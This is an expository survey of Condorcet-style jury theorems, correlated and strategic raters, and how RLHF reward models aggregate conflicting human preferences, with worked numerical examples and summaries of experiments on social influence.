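| 2 | 15% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Majority correct | 70% | 90% |

In the most accurate group, voters err either alone, which leaves the majority correct, or all together, so that three errors produce only one wrong decision. In the least accurate group, errors often come in pairs, and two errors are enough to make a vote of three wrong. The groups have the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations, so they can't be told apart by these measures alone.

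Kaniovski also proved two theorems that reach different conclusions about the effect of correlation. One assumes that votes are dependent only in pairs, with no additional dependence among groups of three or more. Positive correlation then makes a competent jury less accurate, and adding jurors can lower accuracy up to a certain jury size and raise it beyond that. The other theorem uses the distribution of votes closest to independence that has the required correlation. Correlation then has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority of equally competent voters. For the three voters above, accuracy is 79% under the first assumption and 84% under the second.

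Correlation can be harmless in huge groups too. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, constructed a large family of cases in which the average covariance between votes stays positive however many people vote, and the majority still approaches certainty. For example, suppose every voter is right with probability 0.84 on a quarter of questions and 0.52 on the rest, and votes are independent once the question is fixed. Average competence is 0.6 and the correlation between votes is 0.08. The majority in a huge group of these voters is almost never wrong, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. The group that copied its leader 20% of the time had the same average competence and half the correlation, but its majority was wrong 40% of the time.

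Pivato's theorem covers a wider range of combining rules, including averages and votes among many options. The result of a suitable rule approaches the truth as the population grows if each voter's expected vote points clearly enough to the truth, the votes are not too erratic, and the average covariance between voters' errors, given the true answer, shrinks to zero. Individual pairs of voters can still have strongly correlated errors. For example, if each voter's errors correlate at 0.5 with those of ten acquaintances and at 0 with everyone else's, the average correlation is 0.005 in a group of 1,001 and 0.00005 in a group of 100,001.

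Pivato proved that this works for social networks in which correlation is limited to direct contacts, provided that the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people have an enormous number of contacts. The result can also hold when voters discuss their views with each other, as long as nobody becomes too influential. But the condition fails if one source affects everyone. For example, when all annotators follow the same misleading guideline, hiring more of them does not reduce the average correlation.

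The voting rule can matter as well. Suppose five voters each have a competence of 0.6, and three of them always vote alike. Those three decide every simple majority, so the group is right 60% of the time. Counting the three as one vote leaves three independent votes and raises accuracy to 65%. Guillermo Owen made a similar case in 1986 for indirect voting, as in an electoral college, when voters fall into correlated blocs. Grouping votes this way requires knowing who belongs to which bloc.

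### Independence or competence, but not both

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It prevents them from talking to each other and adopts the majority view. Their votes are still not independent, because they read the same bank balance sheets, which look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one adviser wrongly predicts growth, the evidence is more likely to be misleading and the others are more likely to be wrong too. Bad weather that gives all of them headaches can also make their errors coincide.

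The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if events are correlated but do not influence each other, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once those causes are held fixed. Votes that are correlated across many questions may therefore be independent once we fix the question and everything else that affects more than one voter, such as the evidence, shared theories, the instructions, and the heat in the room. The remaining variation comes from accidents that affect only one voter, such as a juror's lapse of attention, and these are plausibly independent.

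But voters must then be competent under each set of circumstances, and sometimes they are not. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Jurors may well be right more often than wrong across all trials, but in this trial most jurors who pay attention will convict, and a juror is likely to be right only by overlooking the evidence.

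The two premises therefore call for different things to be held fixed:

| What is held fixed | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible, since some answers are easier to recognise than others | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible, since voters share evidence and circumstances | Plausible |
| The correct answer and every common cause | Plausible | Implausible, since some evidence is misleading |

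In the top row, if guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Many versions of the theorem hold the correct answer fixed to remove this correlation, but doing so leaves the correlation from shared evidence.

Both premises can be true together for invented questions. But in almost all realistic decisions, no single choice of what to hold fixed makes both plausible. Without both, Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to believe that a huge group is almost never wrong.

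### A theorem that stops short of certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann still assume that votes are independent once every common cause is held fixed, but they weaken the assumption about competence, the probability that a voter is right. All voters have the same competence on any given question, but it can vary from question to question and fall below ½ on some of them. They require only that, for any ε > 0, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as common as a competence of ½ − ε. For example, questions with a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as questions with a competence of 0.3.

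Under these premises, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones, and strictly more accurate apart from degenerate cases. But accuracy approaches a limit that is usually below 1:

*limit = share of easy questions + ½ × share of borderline questions*

A question is easy if competence on it is above one half, hard if it is below one half, and borderline if it is exactly one half. The majority vote of a very large group is right on easy questions, wrong on hard ones, and no better than chance on borderline ones.

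When a group grows, its accuracy on questions with a competence of 0.7 rises by exactly as much as its accuracy on questions with a competence of 0.3 falls. Its average accuracy across the two kinds therefore rises if the easier kind is more common. The same holds for every other pair of competences that add up to 1.

Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on the easy 80% of questions and a 30% chance on the hard 20% (case A). This satisfies the premises. A single voter is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62). The majority vote of eleven voters is right 92% of the time on the easy questions and 8% of the time on the hard ones, or 75% overall. The accuracy of the majority vote cannot exceed 80%, however large the group.

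Now suppose competence is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half (case B). One voter scores 0.65, slightly better than in case A, but a very large group scores only 0.50. Half the questions are at 0.4, and none are at 0.6 to balance them.

| Voters | Case A | Independent voters at 0.62 | Case B | Independent voters at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
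| 11 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

In case B a panel of three is slightly better than a single voter, but larger panels soon become worse. A single voter is already right 90% of the time on the easy questions, so a larger panel can gain little there. On the hard questions a single voter is right 40% of the time, but the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann use a more extreme version, with competence levels of 0.99 and 0.49, and regard it as artificial because it has so few levels and they are so lopsided. That seems fair for the exact numbers. But raters who are excellent on routine items and wrong slightly more than half the time on subtle ones would behave in much the same way, and such pools seem plausible.

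Individual accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so measuring it alone would not show a developer that a large panel helps in case A and hurts in case B. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs several votes per question and reference labels for enough questions to see how competence is distributed.

The size of the majority also means different things in the two cases. In case A, a huge group splits about 70 to 30 on every question, so the size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right. In case B, the group splits 90 to 10 when the majority is right and 60 to 40 when it is wrong. Someone who knew this could follow large majorities, reverse narrow ones and almost always be right. Pivato credits Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman (1984) with the finding that, for some patterns of correlation, a rule under which extra votes can count against an option is more reliable than majority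 vote. Reversing narrow majorities is justified only with strong evidence from reference labels. In case A, the same policy would never apply in a large group, which has no narrow majorities, and would do harm in a small one.

The limit depends on the share of questions that are easy, not on how easy they are. If better training raised competence on the easy questions in case A from 0.7 to 0.9, small panels would improve but the limit would stay at 0.80. If it raised competence on half of the hard questions from 0.3 to 0.55, a single voter's average accuracy would rise by only 0.025, to 0.645, but the accuracy of an eleven-voter majority would rise from 0.75 to 0.81 and the limit would rise to 0.90. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore see a larger role for education and discussion than Condorcet's theorem implies. If huge groups were infallible, informing voters would hardly matter, and letting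 them talk would only endanger their independence. When common causes count as part of the question, sharing evidence in discussion no longer violates the independence premise, and it may turn a hard question into an easy one. Shared evidence can also mislead, so the benefit depends on what voters share.

### Misleading evidence

Pivato reports Dietrich and Christian List's (2004) result that if all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a very large population is no more reliable than those sources. For example, if a thousand raters all check a claim against the same three websites, and each website is independently right 60% of the time, the raters cannot do better than 65%, which is how often a majority of the three websites is right.

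One reply is that voters can gather fresh evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. If the tests err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority of enough doctors will almost certainly reach the right diagnosis. According to the encyclopedia, this is perhaps the only case for infallible crowds, and even here it is implausible that the tests are independent. Tests of the same type may all react to the same harmless substance in the patient's blood.

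Another reply, from Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that systematic incompetence is unstable, because people who found out they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements. This works against the idea that voters are worse than chance on all kinds of question, but not against misleading evidence on some questions. The voters in case A are right 62% of the time overall, so reversing every vote would make them right only 38% of the time. To benefit, they would have to recognise the hard questions, and a misleading question often looks easy.

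Critics also complain that nobody knows voters' exact competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that their premise requires only inequalities. This makes the premise easier to accept, but it is still not easy to check, because the inequality compares how often raters are mildly right with how often they are mildly wrong, and a developer cannot observe either without reference labels.

### Voters who are not equally good

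In the theorems so far, every voter has the same competence. When competence varies, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one, even if all voters are independent and better than chance. One voter with a competence of 0.9 and two with 0.6 reach a correct majority 79% of the time, so the best voter would do better alone. Jacob Paroush (1998) showed that if each new voter is less competent than the last, and competence falls towards one half quickly enough, the accuracy of the majority can also fall towards one half.

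The theorem can be repaired in several ways. A huge group of independent voters is still almost never wrong if every member's competence is above some fixed level that is itself above one half, say 0.51. The same holds if average competence settles above one half, even if some members are worse than chance. But neither condition ensures that each enlargement helps, and Dietrich and Spiekermann remark that such repairs preserve the wrong conclusion. Daniel Berend and Luba Sapir (2005) recovered the more believable conclusion, that larger groups do better, by drawing the whole group at random from a pool of competent voters. This works because enlarging the group no longer means adding weaker and weaker members to a core of experts.

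If the voters' competence is known, the group can weight their votes instead. For independent voters and two equally likely options, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that a voter is right, log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative for a voter who is usually wrong. The voter at 0.9 gets a weight of 2.2 and the others get 0.4 each, so the best voter decides and the group is right with probability 0.90 instead of 0.79.

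Voters can also abstain if they know they are unreliable. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models agents who practise on a series of tasks, learn from feedback how reliable they are, and vote on the final task only if they are confident enough in their reliability. Karge proves a lower bound on the group's accuracy and suggests using the method to reduce false answers from groups of language models. The proof assumes that the agents' private judgements are independent given the truth, and the filter does little to reduce shared error. Each voter in case A would learn they are right 62% of the time, conclude they are better than chance, and vote on the hard questions too. An earlier paper by Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), *To Lead or to be Led*, allows some dependence. It combines unequal competence with an opinion leader and gives a number of voters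 large enough to find the truth.

### More than two options

With more than two options, a group can be reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time. List and Robert Goodin (2001) proved that the option with the most votes is almost certain to be correct in a very large group if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for the correct option and 0.35 and 0.25 for two wrong ones. Out of 10,000 independent voters, about 4,000 will choose the correct option and 3,500 the closest wrong one, so chance is very unlikely to put the wrong option ahead. Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that larger groups also do better than smaller ones in this setting.

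The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as before. If something about a question raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.35 to 0.45 and lowers the correct option's to 0.30, a very large group will choose that wrong option. Adding more options does not prevent a mistake that most people find tempting.

The way the options are divided can also affect competence. The philosopher David Estlund raised this objection, and Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate it with a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. The same decision could be presented as a choice between a two-lane road bridge with plants but no street lights, and any other bridge. Few voters are likely to favour that exact design even when it is the best one, so their competence may be below one half in those cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific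 than the other, and that voters can still be right most of the time because the specific option is seldom correct.

### Whether there is a correct answer

Jury theorems require a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, but that answer need not be a fact about the physical world. If a society's existing agreements determined what is fair, for example, a vote could be right or wrong about that. Some critics object that political choices have no correct answer, only preferences. The encyclopedia accepts that this may be true of some decisions, such as matters of taste.

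The wording of the question often settles whether such an answer exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that British voters asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union would be reporting a preference, while voters asked whether membership is better for the country would be making a judgement that could be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked whether the United Kingdom "should" remain, which can be read either way. There may also be a fact about what most people want. A voter who tries to judge the majority's wishes can then be competent or incompetent in the ordinary sense, and even a voter who reports only their own wishes may be mistaken about them.

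Raters who judge which of two AI responses is "better" face the same ambiguity, since one may take the word to mean more accurate and another more pleasant to read.

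## Theory: raters who want different things or misreport

Raters who interpret "better" differently can disagree without anyone being mistaken. A reward model trained on their labels still gives each response a single score, so fitting the model settles the disagreement, even if the developer never chose a rule for doing so.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points each time a voter ranks it first, one point for second and none for last. This ranks options by how often voters prefer them to each rival, averaged over the rivals.

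Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if a response gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, A gets only 102 points (51 × 2), while B gets 149 (51 + 49 × 2) and C gets 49. B wins because every rater ranks it first or second, whereas 49 raters rank A last.

A reward model fitted to these preferences, with each pair compared equally often, scores B 0.71 above A and A 0.80 above C. Its predictions match the individual comparisons poorly:

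| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are right only on average, and Halpern and colleagues' short proof of the Borda result uses this property. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one, because otherwise adjusting its score would improve the fit. B's predicted rates of 67% and 82% average 74.5%, as do its actual rates of 49% and 100%. A response with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

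The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. The winner also depends on which responses the raters compare. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49, but adding C can make B win, even though every rater prefers B to C. If developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from a pool in which A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the pool.

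Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the mix of responses in the pool can be accidental. Extra paraphrases of C help B against A, though they add no information about what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates. The developer must then decide when two responses count as near-duplicates.

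A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report cases where every rater prefers one response to another, but a fitted model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features scores the other higher. The fit trades off errors across all comparisons, so it can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit pairs that are more numerous or have more influence on the weights.

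Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training get a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. In the example, A wins both of its votes and comes first, so a step that many developers regard as removing noise changes the winner from B to A.

### How much people care

Whether A should win is unclear. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and the Borda count tends to favour such responses over ones with narrower support. Critics object that the rule can favour bland options. The choice between A and B would be easier if the developer knew how strongly each group felt, but a preference label does not record that.

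Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of 80 high-income users by 1 unit and raises it for each of 20 low-income users by 10 units. The net benefit is 120 units, yet 80% of the labels favour omitting the grant, so the reward model learns to favour omitting it too. If the users had rated the benefit on a common scale, the average would have favoured mentioning it. However, averaging gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

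A reward model ranks responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. This may hold for ordinary noise, but not for a grant that matters greatly to one group and hardly at all to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

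Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model in which people's values for different responses follow a joint normal distribution, and also proves that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal it. For example, suppose raters split evenly on every pair among three responses. If two of the responses are near-copies, and people who like one like the other about as much, roughly half the raters will pick the third response as the best and a quarter will pick each copy. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each response will get a third of the choices.

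Developers can also look for signs that pooled labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tested the models on answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. One of the new models did so in 32% of cases, but this fell to 13% when the researchers judged responses by the low end of the range. Judged that way, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The improvement therefore required penalising responses on which the labels conflicted, as well as modelling the disagreement.

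### Many raters from few groups

Even if all raters report their preferences perfectly, those preferences may be correlated, because people in the same community or profession tend to share values. The error is then in the developer's estimate of what the whole population wants, not in the individual ratings.

Suppose that in half of a country's many communities 80% of people prefer blunt answers, and in the other half 20% do, so that overall support is 50%. A developer picks four communities at random and recruits 250 raters in each. The estimate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 people drawn from the whole country. The correlation between two people in the same community is 0.36, so by Kish's formula for clustered samples the 1,000 raters give only as much precision as 11 people chosen independently. Recruiting a million more in the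 same four communities would leave that number at 11. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over 100 communities, with ten in each, would raise it to 236.

This calculation assumes that the developer picks communities at random. If the raters are whoever signs up, the sample may also be biased.

### Can a jury theorem justify a public vote?

Some people who want the public to decide how AI systems should behave appeal to the jury theorems, which suggest that a large electorate is likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, accept that weaker premises can make such a theorem more realistic, but argue that its advocates must still show that those premises hold for the particular question about AI.

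Steingrüber and Baum also see a tension here, because the theorem requires a correct answer, while one reason to consult the public is uncertainty about whether questions of value have objectively correct answers. If they do, a panel of ethics experts could use the same theorem to defend its own majority verdicts. The public would then need some further advantage over the panel, such as greater competence or less shared error.

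These objections do not apply to other arguments for public control. One is that people should have a say in rules that affect them, so that nobody imposes values on them without justification. This argument does not require the public to be good at finding facts, but it does not settle how to combine what people say.

### Lotteries over answers and over raters

Conitzer and colleagues recommend voting theory for conflicts of value. It compares ways of combining preferences by their properties, such as whether a majority's favourite always wins. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) would apply voting theory at every stage of development, including the decision whether to build a system at all. They point out that people who never label anything may still have views on which labels to use and whom to trust to provide them.

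In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) recommend a *maximal lottery*, which picks a response at random with probabilities that depend on people's preferences. To compare two lotteries, draw a response from each and see which of the two more people prefer. On average over such draws, a maximal lottery does at least as well as any other lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so it always picks A in the example with 51 and 49 raters.

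Random choice is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank colours in the orders red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. The Borda count gives all three the same score, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that chance details of training could then make an RLHF system favour one of them.

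They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, approximates a maximal lottery. The method trains a system to produce responses that people would prefer to those of any rival system, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the best response is worth, in the worst case, about η/2 times as much, on average over people, as what the maximal lottery delivers. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person has a better worst case. For the Borda winner, the worst-case factor is at least about η and may grow as fast as η².

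But in the first example, the maximal lottery always gives 49 raters their last choice, while the Borda count selects a compromise. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. Random answers may be acceptable for questions of style but would be a poor way to handle questions of fact.

Developers can also choose raters by lottery. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drew a panel of 145 people from the raters in PRISM, using quotas to keep it close to the US adult population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They trained some models only on the panel's preferences and others on all the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. They judged the models against 75 principles that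 came from a representative US panel. The models trained on the drawn panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the results, and the weighted models did better than unweighted ones trained on all the raters.

This supports choosing raters to match the population whose values serve as the test. The gap between the panel and the weighted version is harder to interpret, because Sana and colleagues prove that the two have the same training objective on average over many draws. The gap may be partly due to the one panel they drew. Their quotas also treat each attribute separately, so the panel could have the right share of young people and of religious people but the wrong share of young religious people. Even a random sample of 145 people has a typical error of about 4 percentage points, too large to distinguish 51% support from 49%.

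### When lying pays

Under the Borda count, the 51 raters who prefer A can make it win by falsely reporting the order A, C, B, which gives A 102 points, C 100 and B 98. In a labelling task, they would choose C whenever it appears beside B. If three of the other 49 respond by moving C to the top of their own rankings, C wins with 103 points, although every rater prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators whose labels train a reward model have the same incentive to misreport.

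Another voting rule would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by lying about their ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

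Gibbard (1978) extended the result to rules that use chance. The strategyproof ones are mixtures of dictatorships and rules that always choose between the same two options. Maximal lotteries do not have this form, so voters can manipulate them too.

The theorem does not show how often voters can gain by lying, or whether they know enough to do so. In the example, B leads A by 47 points, so no single rater can change the winner. RLHF is more sensitive than an election because even one false label can slightly shift the scores, and therefore the probability of each response.

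### Dishonest votes from people who want the truth

Voters can have a reason to vote against their own judgement even when they all want the same outcome. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1996) proved this in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. A juror's vote changes a majority verdict only if the other jurors are evenly split, and an even split is evidence about the case. A rational juror therefore votes for what is probably true if the others are split, which can differ from what the juror's own evidence suggests.

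Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote whether an answer contains an error, and half of all answers do. Each reviewer finds an existing error 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound answers. If a reviewer finds nothing, the answer is 69% likely to be sound. But if the other two vote honestly, this reviewer's vote matters only when one of them found an error and the other did not. In that case an error is 54% likely, even counting the reviewer's own failure to find one, because false alarms are rare. The reviewer should therefore vote "error". If this reviewer always votes "error" and the other two vote honestly, the group's accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%.

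Austen-Smith and Banks found that voting in line with one's own evidence is rational under majority rule only if majority rule is the best way to combine the voters' evidence. Here a better rule would reject an answer whenever any reviewer finds an error. That rule is right 83% of the time if everyone votes honestly, and no reviewer has a reason to vote dishonestly.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) applies this reasoning to unanimous verdicts. When conviction requires every vote, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore decide that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict too. Such votes weaken the protection that unanimity is supposed to give the innocent.

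The effect can be large. Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each juror's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The jurors consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. In equilibrium, where no juror gains by changing strategy, jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote to convict 82% of the time. The jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, honest voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 4% of innocent defendants and acquit 12% of guilty ones. As a unanimous jury gets larger, the share of innocent defendants it convicts rises slightly, approaching 23%.

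Both models assume that voters know the voting rule and reason carefully about when their vote matters. Paid annotators who never learn how others voted seem unlikely to reason this way. The models also leave out discussion, which would let jurors share their evidence before voting. The more useful lesson for a developer is that the threshold for accepting an answer should depend on which mistakes reviewers tend to make.

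### The mean and the median

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters may rank the options in any order. But when the result is a number, each rater often has an ideal value and likes the result less the further it is from that value in either direction. In that case, the median is strategyproof, but the mean is not.

Suppose nine raters report 40 and a tenth believes that the right score is 60. If the tenth rater is honest, the mean is 42. If the tenth rater reports 100, the mean rises to 46, which is closer to 60. The median is 40 in both cases. A rater above the median cannot raise it by reporting an even higher number, and reporting a number below it could only move it the wrong way. (With an even number of raters, the rule has to take one of the two middle values instead of their midpoint. With two raters at 40 and 60, the second could report 80 and move the midpoint from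 50 to 60.)

A coordinated majority can distort both the mean and the median. If six of the ten raters agree to report 100 while the other four honestly report 40, the mean is 76 and the median is 100. The majority has more control over the median because the four honest reports don't affect it. The median also doesn't correct shared errors. If most raters honestly score a misleading answer 20 points too high, the median will be too high as well.

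### Strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to RLHF. In its model, k labellers each compare n pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. A labeller's value for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights differ between labellers. Each labeller wants the trained system to give responses that they value, and can misreport by labelling as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximise the average value across labellers.

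They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeller's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of average value. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeller 2 only about feature 2. Response a has ½ of each feature, and response b has ¾ of feature 1 and none of feature 2. With honest labels, the method chooses a, because its total value is 1 and b's is ¾, and labeller 1 gets ½. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, a's apparent total falls to ½ while b's stays at ¾, so the method chooses b and labeller 1 gets ¾.

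In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result of this method almost worthless. A simplified version of the proof uses ten labellers. Nine value response a at 1 each and response b at 0, while the tenth values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Response b also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The tenth labeller pretends to care about this feature so much that b appears to be worth slightly more than 9 to them. The system switches to b, and the total value falls from 9 to 0.01.

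The tenth labeller can do this without stating any numbers, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, always choosing responses with a certain feature looks like a very strong preference for it. The example depends on letting one labeller's apparent preference outweigh those of nine others, and a tighter limit on each labeller's influence would reduce the damage. The example proves that the method has no useful worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't estimate the harm in a typical case.

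Preventing all manipulation can also lead to much worse choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. They treat labelling as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves few strategyproof methods other than dictatorship, where one labeller decides the result. Suppose there are ten labellers and the dictator values response a at 1 and b at just under 1. The other nine value a at almost 0 and b at 1. The system chooses a, with a total value of about 1, although b would have given almost 10. The worst case gets worse with more labellers, but a dictator does no harm when all of them agree.

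To avoid this limit, they also assume that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians the data permit.

If the weights are known exactly, only the sign of each median matters. The system provides as much as possible of a feature with a positive median and as little as possible of one with a negative median. A labeller who wants more of a feature already counts on the positive side, so exaggerating cannot turn a negative median positive. Each labeller therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. But this strategyproofness only covers labellers acting alone, and a coordinated majority can still set the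 sign of every median.

With a limited number of labels, errors in the estimated weights can flip a sign, and the method is only approximately strategyproof. The upper limit on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling n halves it. The limit on the loss of average value has one part that shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of labellers, and another that grows as k/√n. If k doubles, n must quadruple to keep the second part from growing, which takes eight times as many labels in total.

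The first part of that limit also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as labellers join. The median does so if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not if they are lopsided. In the college example, 80% of users have a weight of −1 for information about the grant and 20% have +10. The average weight is +1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many users join. The method would therefore train the chatbot to leave out the grant, as standard RLHF does, even if every user were honest.

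## Experiments on groups of people who see each other's answers

The formulas for averages and majority votes take the correlation between raters as given. Experimenters can create this correlation by letting some people see each other's answers, and then compare them with people who answered alone. Because the experimenters assign people to these groups at random, any consistent difference between the groups must come from seeing the answers, not from who was in each group.

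### Closer together but no closer to the truth

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich, run in twelve sessions of twelve people. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, giving five successive estimates for each. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. On two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw every member's answers from all earlier rounds. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs and a less accurate one earned less or nothing, so nobody had a financial reason to agree with the others or mislead them.

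Most first estimates were too low, but a few were so high that the ordinary average was far above the truth:

| Question | Truth | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

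The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates, which reduces the effect of very large numbers. For guesses of 10 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. The average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77% of cases on the logarithmic scale, but in only 21% on the ordinary scale. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured spread and error in logarithms.

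When the students could see other people's answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply over the five rounds, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly. Even this small gain may have been due to the design, because the students saw the ordinary average, which was too high and pulled their low estimates up towards the truth. But each condition produced only 24 group results, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

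Lorenz and colleagues also measured how central the truth was among the twelve estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh largest estimates, and 0 if it lay outside the range of estimates. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point. Yet the students became more confident in their estimates than they did when they answered alone.

The analysis left out four joke entries, absurdly high numbers that students typed to see how far they could move the displayed average or stretch the graph.

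### What the spread was worth

Suppose the truth is 20 and five people estimate 8, 12, 15, 18 and 22. Their average is 15, and the range includes the truth. After seeing each other's answers, they revise to 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17. The average is still 15, but the truth now lies outside the range. An analyst who assumes independent answers would put the standard error of the average at 2.4 before the exchange and 0.7 after it, but the actual error is 5 both times. The wide spread of the original estimates indicated that the average might be well off, and the exchange removed most of that spread.

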